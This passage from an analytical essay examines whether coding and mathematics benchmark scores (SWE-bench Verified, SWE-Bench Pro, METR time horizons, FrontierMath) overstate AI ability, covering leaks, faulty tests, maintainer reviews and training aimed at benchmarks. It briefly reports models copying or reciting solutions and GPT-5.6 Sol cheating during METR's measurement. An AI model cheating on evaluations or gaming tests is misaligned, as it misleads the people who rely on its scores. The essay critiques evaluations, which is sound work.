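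This shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how many points that added to their scores. The best clue to the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 points on the benchmark. In one of these tasks, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced this setting.

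OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop the benchmark, because Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But the evidence of leaks involved OpenAI's own model too, and anyone can inspect the examples of faulty tests.

### Faults that push the score in opposite directions

| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The model has seen the solution | Gemini recites a fix from the task number | Too high |
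| The tests reject correct work | The tests require a function name that the task doesn't give | Too low |
| The tests accept poor work | A patch fixes the issue but breaks code that no test covers | Too high |

These faults can partly cancel out. A leaked solution is worth most on a task with over-strict tests, because it supplies the name or setting that the model could not have worked out. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the faulty ones from memory. Its score is 80%, but it has solved 369 of the 418 tasks in which OpenAI found no fault, or 88%. Its score is too low as a measure of its success on fair tasks, even though leaks have raised it. (Leaks may have helped on the 369 as well.)

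Over-strict tests make progress look slower as models approach the highest score possible without leaked material, which is about 84% if none of the 82 faulty tasks can be solved. Leaks can make progress look faster if newer models have seen more of the leaked material.

OpenAI's audit was poorly suited to finding tests that bad code can pass, because it started from problems that a model often failed. Finding such tests requires someone to read the patches that pass.

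### Reviewing patches that pass

METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this on a small scale. METR gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects outside SWE-bench to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each issue had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and judged that none were fit to merge.

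Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. Even if maintainers would merge half of such patches, they would reject all four about one time in 16, so the result is weak evidence of the true rate. The reasons for rejection are more informative. All four patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these patches acceptable, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole job, so the patches could still save work.

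METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a much larger study on SWE-bench Verified itself. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches written by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 265 of them had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. It also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

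Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68:

adjusted merge rate = share of tasks with a mergeable patch / 0.68

A model with mergeable patches for 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below. These two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and had a mergeable patch for 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

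The 68% comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error estimates leave out the uncertainty from that small sample. The true figure could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%. The average gap would then be between about 16 and 30 points, which is large even at the low end.

METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as unmergeable, which looks doubtful after OpenAI's audit. As a check, maintainers read 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work, though the patches weren't a random sample. This result is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests should be most common. A patch that fails a bad test may also be wrong anyway.

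### Did the gap widen?

METR fitted one straight line to the five models' test scores and another to their merge rates. The test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the merge rates. METR calls this only suggestive, and the result changes a good deal with the choice of data. The ranges below extend about two standard errors either side of each estimate.

| Data | Extra rise in test scores (points a year) | Approximate 95% range |
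|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 9.6 | −1 to 20 |
| All models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 6 to 25 |
| Without GPT-5, adjusted | 4.1 | −20 to 28 |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | −12.1 | −32 to 8 |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 21.4 | 7 to 36 |
| pytest only, adjusted | 23.7 | 3 to 44 |

METR left GPT-5 out of one comparison because it was not the best model when it was released, and omitting it was enough to more than halve the estimate. The ranges cover chance variation in the patches, but not in the choice of the five models METR tested.

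The gap between test scores and merge rates can also grow in points without models getting any worse at writing acceptable code. METR's figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted merge rates by about 18. If maintainers had accepted a constant share of the patches that passed, the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year. It widened by 9.6, so the share of passing patches that maintainers would merge was roughly steady or rising slightly.

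METR also converted both results into time horizons, which gives the ratio g directly.

| Model | Horizon by tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers (minutes) | Ratio g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 | 6 |

Between the first model and the last, g tripled, but nearly all of the increase came in the step to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and g showed no clear trend after that. The high value for GPT-5 fits METR's observation that GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of Anthropic's models. These ratios are rough. Most of the benchmark's tasks take a person between a few minutes and an hour, so a two-minute horizon is an extrapolation. METR's 95% range for the difference in doubling times runs from 158 months longer for merge horizons than for test horizons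 to 2 months shorter, which METR itself says is too wide to take seriously.

The delay between the two trends is easier to estimate. In the middle of the period, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 points below the test score, which was rising by 28 points a year, so merge rates trailed by about 10 months. Any growth in that delay is as uncertain as the difference between the slopes.

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew the much bolder conclusion from the same merge rates that AI had not improved at programming for over a year. The blog removed one model at a time and predicted its merge rate from the rest. A flat line predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step up in late 2024 and 0.0129 for METR's rising line.

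Five data points are too few for this test to show much. A line fitted to four noisy points often predicts worse than their average, even when the trend is real. LessWrong commenters on *Are LLMs not getting better?* also pointed out that METR had mixed flagship models with cheaper ones, and that the sample ended before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers saw as a clear step up. If the flat line were right, the gap would have widened as fast as test scores rose. METR's data can't rule out either that or a constant gap for 2025.

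### Style, conventions and feedback

Many rejections were for poor code quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's standards, rather than for patches that didn't work. For Anthropic's models, these problems made up a growing share of failures. The merge rate hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but it doesn't reflect the progress between them, since many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now fell short only on quality.

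The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor who forgets the documentation can add it after a reviewer points it out. METR acknowledges this difference and doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. It thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the quality problems. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that coding agents submitting pull requests on GitHub succeeded when they responded to reviewers' specific requests and moved towards what the reviewers wanted.

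Standards also vary between projects. Open-source projects with hundreds of contributors need strict rules, but one of the LessWrong commenters merges everything the AI writes in a one-person project and deals with problems as they come up. For that kind of work, the test score may be close to the right measure.

Maintainers' fussiness over details can't explain the whole gap. METR also counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' scores by this standard were still only about half their test scores, and the yearly improvement in the two still differed by about 10 points. Some patches passed the tests but failed to solve the problem or broke other code.

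Breaking a project's conventions can cause problems later that no test run today would reveal. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from the coding company Cognition, gives an example. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then wrote the other lines directly to the error output. The program behaves correctly now, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to the new place and the rest will still go to the error output. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that maintainers raised during code review, such as compatibility, into separate tests. Many patches that passed the ordinary tests failed these.

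Training for the test is one possible cause of the gap. Developers have bought many training tasks in the same form as SWE-bench Verified, and training that rewards only passing hidden tests doesn't reward writing documentation. Some gap would exist even without such training, because the tests don't measure documentation. METR didn't compare models with and without this training.

### The successors

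When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It had found fewer leaks there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. A day later, a LessWrong user published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which audited 100 randomly chosen tasks, relying partly on Claude's analysis. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the required feature. The audit also found a task whose tests would reject a correct solution. The task asked for an "is not one of" comparison, but its tests came from a version of the software with a bug.

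OpenAI audited the public part of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026 and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). This time the percentages are out of all 731 public tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

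The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the audit is right, 80.3% is higher than it should be. By the agents' count, 531 tasks were sound and about 30 of the broken ones had tests that were too lenient. A model that passed all of these and no others would score 77%, so the best model must have passed at least two dozen tasks with over-strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. It might have guessed what the tests required, or it might have copied the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models copied the solution from the project's history of changes. The firm switched to a test called DeepSWE, which changed the order of its ranking of coding agents.

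Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks, which would be the simplest way to see how much of the trend remains. Ganhotra adds that developers increasingly report results on their own internal coding tests, which outsiders can't check.

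Cognition's FrontierCode, released in June 2026, is meant to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a patch. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. A patch gets zero if it fails any requirement for merging, and otherwise gets a score for quality. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. These scores can't be compared with SWE-bench scores to measure the gap between passing tests and writing acceptable code, because FrontierCode's tasks are different and much harder.

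Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false passes on FrontierCode than on SWE-Bench Pro, but this is Cognition's assessment of its own benchmark, and the company also sells a coding agent. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which guards against leaks but makes an independent audit harder. In the current version, any run that looked up the solution online scores zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

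*Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes another new test, which uses code that was never public. The company licensed the code from businesses and set tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best agent in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. The test has only ten tasks, so a different ten could have produced a very different score.

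## METR's time horizon: can targeted training bend the trend?

SWE-bench Verified was the main measure of coding ability for about a year and a half, which is too short a period for a long-range forecast. METR's time horizon puts models from 2019 to 2026 on a single scale. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, considers it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. If training on tasks like METR's raises the horizon faster than it raises ability at other work, the dates forecast by extending the trend will be too early.

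### How METR measures a horizon

METR first pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do each task as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times only, so one very slow person affects the result less than in an ordinary average. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long, whereas an ordinary average would give 70. A task typically gets about four human attempts, according to Fithian, but for 29% of tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

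AI models then attempt each task about six times, and a program scores every attempt. METR also looks for attempts that cheated, using language models, keyword searches and human reviewers. Finally, it fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

This is the earlier success formula rewritten with base-2 logarithms, where p is the success rate, t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A β of 0.7 in this version corresponds to a β of about 1 in the earlier one. At that value, the odds of success roughly halve each time the task length doubles, so a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

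A model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks usually solves some of them every time and fails others every time. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that included its time horizon, then about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all passed or all failed. If the attempts were independent and had METR's fitted probabilities of success, this would happen about 60% of the time. Most failures therefore seem to come from something specific that the model can't do, which training can often fix.

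### The trend and its revisions

METR's original paper, first released as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon of AI models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR estimates that horizons grew about sixfold over the next nine months, doubling about every three and a half months.

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its test set, revised 53, and removed 15 that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). This raised the total from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 of its 33 models again.

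| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 | 197 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 (range 129–211) | 131 (range 107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

METR didn't retest the earliest models, so the first row mixes old and new estimates. The other rows show that growth has sped up on both sets of tasks, and that replacing some software tasks with others shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different trend because they come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

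These differences in doubling time change a forecast by more than a year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks, which would have to double almost five times to reach a working month of 167 hours. That would take 32 months at 197 days per doubling, 21 months at 131 days and less than 15 months at 89 days. The original paper's extrapolation put the one-month horizon in 2030.

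During 2026, models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure their time horizons reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 16 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally, because there are few very long tasks and many of their lengths are guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made METR's measurement of that model hard to interpret.

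People who wanted a figure for later models had to estimate one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons. It estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for the best models of September 2026. Naam uses such figures to argue that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. But METR never measured the 26.7-hour horizon, and an error in the conversion would look just like a change in the gap.

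The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues introduced a new set of tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It also reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, and that others are more open-ended, including some that require judgement. The new tasks should help METR tell the strongest models apart again. But their lengths are again estimates, and Fithian points out that the old relation between human time and difficulty may not hold for longer tasks. If difficulty hardly rises between, say, two-day and two-week tasks, a model that can do the former will soon be able to do the latter, and the trend will appear to jump.

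### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

In 2025 the leading models had horizons between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. Most of METR's longer tasks come from a collection called HCAST, and the paper that introduced it describes every task, so a developer would know what to order from data vendors. The tasks in the one-to-four-hour range are mostly machine-learning jobs and capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into a practice computer system to find a hidden string. OpenAI had openly said that it was training its Codex models for these skills.

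The post also suggests that a developer's priorities can lower a model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took between one and two hours, but none that took between two and four. Those failures pulled the curve down, so its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. There were only six of the longer tasks, and most were capture-the-flag contests, so one subject could strongly affect the estimate. Anthropic may have held back on cybersecurity training because of the danger of misuse, though this is the post's guess.

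A simplified calculation shows how far a few extra successes could move a horizon. Suppose that all 14 tasks take exactly two hours, that β is 0.7, and that the model's horizon is 60 minutes. Its chance of solving each task is

p = σ(0.7 × (log₂ 60 − log₂ 120)) = σ(−0.7) = 0.33

so it should solve about 4.6 of the 14. Now suppose that the developer trains it on similar tasks and it solves two more. Its success rate rises to 6.6 / 14, or 47%. The horizon that gives this success rate on two-hour tasks is about 108 minutes. Two tasks have nearly doubled the horizon, which would normally take about six months on the original trend.

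METR doesn't fit those tasks alone, though. When β is fixed and every task has equal weight, the best-fitting h is the one at which the predicted number of successes, added up over all the tasks, equals the actual number. The curve can account for two more successes by raising its predictions a little everywhere. Take an invented suite that has 60 other tasks as well as the 14:

| Task length | Number of tasks | Expected successes, h = 60 minutes | Expected successes, h = 70 minutes |
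|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20 | 16.0 | 16.5 |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 13.4 | 14.0 |
| 2 hours | 14 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| All | 74 | 37.1 | 39.1 |

Here the two extra successes raise the horizon from 60 minutes to 70, which is about a fifth of a doubling. The effect is the same whichever tasks they come from, because the horizon depends only on the total number of successes. This is why *How to game the METR plot* could reproduce the exponential trend in horizons using only each model's overall accuracy and a fixed β of 0.7.

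In METR's actual method, it matters somewhat which tasks a model solves, because METR fits β separately for each model and gives less weight to tasks from large groups of similar ones. METR also resamples the tasks to see how much the horizon depends on the selection. For Opus 4.5 on the old tasks, the 95% range ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, wrote of having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The effect of two lucky or well-rehearsed tasks is well within that uncertainty, so the post is right that readers shouldn't infer much from one model's position on the chart.

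### Does the shape of the curve create the trend?

*How to game the METR plot* also suggests that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the assumed curve. Commenters tested this. A METR employee refitted the data with a cruder curve, and the horizons still grew exponentially. Another commenter estimated success at each task length using only tasks of similar length, without assuming an overall shape for the curve. The error ranges widened a little, but the trend was much the same. The post's author then put less weight on the choice of curve, and thought the match between the topics of METR's tasks and the developers' priorities was the bigger worry.

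Fithian reached a similar result with a different method, which estimated each model's ability from its successes and failures, on a scale that is not in hours. When rescaled to fit METR's chart, these estimates were almost identical to METR's (R² = 0.996). The horizon estimates don't use release dates, so the exponential growth comes from the models' results and not from the method. Rehearsal could still have improved those results.

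### How much growth targeted training could explain

In the invented suite above, doubling the horizon takes about nine extra successes. The model fails 9.4 of the 14 two-hour tasks, so a developer that trained it to solve all of them would gain about one doubling, or four months of growth at the recent pace. After that, the two-hour tasks couldn't raise the horizon any further. Between the first version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon on METR's new tasks rose from 3.5 minutes to 320, which is six and a half doublings, more than targeted training of one model for one range of tasks can explain.

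METR's chart already showed six years of growth when METR published it in March 2025. Any preparation for the chart itself can have affected only later models.

The January revision gives a partial test of whether targeted training bent the trend. If developers had trained the models of 2025 narrowly on tasks like those in the original set, the models' horizons should have dropped when METR added new tasks. They rose instead, by 55% for GPT-5, 29% for OpenAI's o3 and 11% for Opus 4.5, while two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. This is some evidence against narrow training, but not strong evidence, because the error ranges are wide and all of the added tasks also came from HCAST, whose descriptions anyone can read. Developers who trained their models on programming and cybersecurity in general would have prepared them equally well for the new tasks and the old ones.

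That broader kind of training is harder to rule out, because developers can keep extending it to longer tasks. Once a model has mastered two-hour tasks, its developer can buy four-hour tasks, then eight-hour ones, as METR and other test makers do. Kwa concedes that developers can train on any kind of task that METR can grade automatically. If developers and test makers make their tasks more realistic at the same pace, METR's overestimate of real performance might stay constant, but developers spend far more on training tasks than anyone spends on tests.

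The acceleration is more suspect than the long-run trend. Horizons have grown faster since 2023, and faster still since 2024, when developers were turning to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. If ability on real work had kept doubling at the long-run pace of every 197 days while METR's horizon doubled every 131 days, the ratio g would have doubled about every 13 months and grown almost sevenfold in three years.

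The acceleration may have other explanations. Reinforcement learning may have improved AI's performance on all kinds of tasks, as it did in some of the fine-tuning experiments. AI may also be speeding up AI research itself. According to Newsroom America, METR estimated in one study that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Finally, METR may have misjudged how long its longest tasks take people.

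### Are the human times right?

METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and estimated how long people would take on the rest. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the acceleration measured for 2025.

Suppose METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are right for the short tasks but double the true length for the longest ones. If the models' true time horizon grows from one hour to eight, it doubles three times, but METR's chart would show it growing from one hour to 16, which is four doublings. A true doubling time of six months would then look like four and a half months. This error would be enough to produce a speed-up like the one in the table, even if the models' true rate of progress stayed the same.

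Other errors shift every horizon by a similar factor and hardly affect the slope. METR leaves out failed human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are, since people who fail have often spent a long time trying. When ErnestScribbler took those failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. But METR's contractors don't know the code they are working on, and METR says its times probably overstate how long an expert would take. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer, not by someone who knows the project. So an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

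One Google DeepMind engineer called the benchmark many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. Transformer complains that people endlessly repost screenshots of the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR itself rejects this reading, because the benchmark's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and because most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. Even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to sort out.

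This criticism is right about what an eight-hour horizon means, but it doesn't show that the trend is wrong. A forecaster could accept all of it and still expect AI's performance on ordinary work to follow the same curve some years later. That expectation depends on whether AI has been improving as fast on tasks less like METR's.

### Messier tasks

METR's data allow a limited test. Its researchers rated how "messy" their tasks were, meaning how much they involved the complications of ordinary work that tidy benchmarks leave out. In the original paper, models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of similar length, but their success rates on both improved at a similar pace.

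If this pattern holds on the right scale, the gap is constant. Suppose success on clean tasks rises from 50% to 75%, while success on messy tasks of the same length rises from 30% to 55%. The difference stays at 20 points. The odds on clean tasks are 2.3 times those on messy tasks at first, and 2.5 times at the end. With a β of 0.7, the ratio of the horizons is almost the same as the ratio of the odds, so g barely changes. (Closer to 100%, a constant difference in points would hide a growing ratio.)

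This is the most direct support for the constant-gap assumption in METR's data, but it covers only a small part of the difference between benchmark tasks and real work. A program scores even the messiest of these tasks, so developers can train on similar ones. METR describes the tasks overall as much cleaner than work that people pay for. Its later research found that performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, and the maintainers' reviews of SWE-bench patches confirmed this. Those reviews covered too few models to show whether the drop was growing.

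### Other kinds of work

METR also reports similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. Horizons in mathematics are close to those in software. Horizons for visual computer use, in which a model reads a screen and works the mouse and keyboard, are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. That gap is five to seven doublings, or roughly two years if horizons double every 131 days. The gap is even larger for tasks away from the computer. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

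A constant ratio predicts parallel trends, and these trends are evidence against the view that AI has improved only in software. But both sides of this comparison are benchmarks. Developers want AI that can use office software, so they buy copies of programs such as Slack to train it in, and they report scores on computer-use tests. Two fields could improve at the same rate because developers train equally hard for both, so the result doesn't show how AI progresses in a field that nobody trains for.

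For some work, a time horizon can't be measured sensibly, because the method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. According to Fithian, METR found little connection between human time and AI difficulty for questions about videos. Mertens and colleagues later found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with whether a model could do it. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, and Kwa doesn't know why there was no correlation.

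The constant-gap assumption has a problem if an AI is about as likely to succeed at an eight-hour task as at a ten-minute one. Its 50% horizon could then lie almost anywhere, and a small improvement could move it from minutes to days, so the ratio g has no stable value. For work like this, it is better to compare success rates on the same tasks over time.

### A subtask model of the trend

A simple model connects the trend to the growth of training data, and gives a prediction for fields that have little. Treat a long task as a chain of n subtasks, each of which takes a person one minute, and suppose that the AI fails each one with probability ε. It completes the whole task only if it gets every subtask right:

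success rate = (1 − ε)^n

This equals 50% when n is about 0.69 / ε. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% therefore doubles the horizon from 69 to 138 minutes, so small improvements on short steps lead to large improvements on long tasks.

Suppose errors fall as the amount of relevant training data D increases, with ε proportional to 1 / D^a. The horizon is then proportional to D^a, so it grows exponentially if the data do, and it grows faster when developers buy data faster. If a = 1, a horizon that doubles every four months requires eight times as much data each year.

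Purchases from experts don't seem to be growing that fast. Mercor's revenue, for example, rose by 70% in a year. If its data grew in proportion, a would have to be about 4 to produce the trend. Errors would then fall to a sixteenth each time the data doubled, and they usually fall far more slowly. In this model, most of the growth has to come from other sources, such as solutions that AI models write themselves, repeated attempts at the same training tasks, and more computing power.

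The model also has to change to fit METR's results. If the AI made errors at random, it would succeed on only 6% of tasks four times as long as its horizon, compared with 20% on METR's curve with a β of 0.7. Repeated attempts at the same task would also often have different outcomes, but they usually all succeed or all fail. It makes more sense to treat ε as the share of subtask types that the AI has not yet learned. An AI that can't read a certain file format fails every time a task requires it, until it learns how and then solves the task every time. More varied training data then raises the horizon by covering more subtask types, which is how Kokotajlo expects developers to automate one job after another.

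The prediction for fields with little data depends on transfer. Suppose that each unit of software data is worth a fraction s of a unit of the other field's own data, so that

useful data = own data + s × software data

The table assumes that a = 1 and that software data grow eightfold each year, so that the software horizon does too.

| The other field | Its horizon after one year | The ratio g between software and this field |
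|---|---|---|
| Its own data also grow eightfold | 8 times as long | Constant |
| Its own data grow by 20%, with no transfer | 1.2 times as long | Grows 6.7-fold |
| Almost no data of its own, with s = 1% | 8 times as long | Constant at 100 |
| Developers start buying, and its data grow 20-fold | 20 times as long | Falls to 40% of its old value |

If nothing transfers, a field without data falls further behind every year. If even 1% transfers, the field stays far behind but improves at the same rate as software. Targeted training could therefore bend METR's trend without bending the trend in real work, but only if transfer is very weak or getting weaker. A developer that switched from training on general programming tasks to training on close copies of METR's tasks would reduce s and increase g.

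Computer use fits both the first and third rows. Its horizons are up to 100 times shorter than those for software but grow at a similar rate, which could reflect either a small, steady amount of transfer or the data that developers buy for it. Fields where nobody can sell training tasks, because nobody can write an automatic check, would separate the two explanations, but they are also the hardest to measure. METR's Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, told MIT Technology Review that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

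## Mathematics: FrontierMath and problems no human had solved

Mathematics is a good place to look for inflated scores. A program can check a numerical answer instantly, so developers can train on as many problems as they can buy or generate, and one developer paid for FrontierMath, the best-known hard benchmark. Researchers can also test whether a model can prove something nobody has proved before, which few other fields allow, and the model can't have memorised such a proof.

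### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath from original problems by professional mathematicians. The first 300, called Tiers 1 to 3, range from advanced undergraduate to early graduate level, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes an account by a contributor to Tier 4. Tier 4 has 50 harder problems, each of which had to be one that a professional would work on or give to a very gifted collaborator. The answer had to be a single exact number, typically of 20 digits or more, even when the question was abstract.

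The answers are numbers too long to guess, and a program can check them immediately, so the problems would also make good training data.

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of it. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published by Epoch AI, explains that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was the funder. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement, and in January Fortune (2025) called it "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

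OpenAI's access to the problems mattered more than its funding. It owned the 300 problems and had both the questions and the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. When OpenAI announced its 25% score, there was no held-out set to check it against. Epoch AI was still finalising one of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions.

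Epoch AI's reply to the post mentioned only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. One commenter offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse to put this in writing. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide o3's development.

### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

Epoch AI published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). The model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed, and OpenAI explained the gap by saying it had tuned the released model for speed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives other possible reasons. OpenAI may have used better supporting software or let the model think for longer, and it tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

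The lower score embarrassed OpenAI, but it is some evidence that the released o3 had not memorised the answers. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of those 290 problems, and a model that had memorised a quarter of those solutions would have scored at least 20%. This doesn't rule out memorisation in the version that OpenAI tested in December, which may have been a different model.

### Comparing held-out and accessible problems

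Epoch AI has since published several comparisons between the problems OpenAI can see in full and the rest. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI has the questions for all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, but not the solutions to 53 of them. In Tier 4, OpenAI has neither the questions nor the solutions for 20 of the 48 private problems.

| Model and tier | Solved, with solutions available to OpenAI | Solved, held out |
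|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The 10-point difference in Tiers 1 to 3 is in the direction a leak would produce, but it is not statistically significant. Its standard error is about 7.5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 25 points. Adding more problems to the accessible set would barely narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 53 held-out problems.

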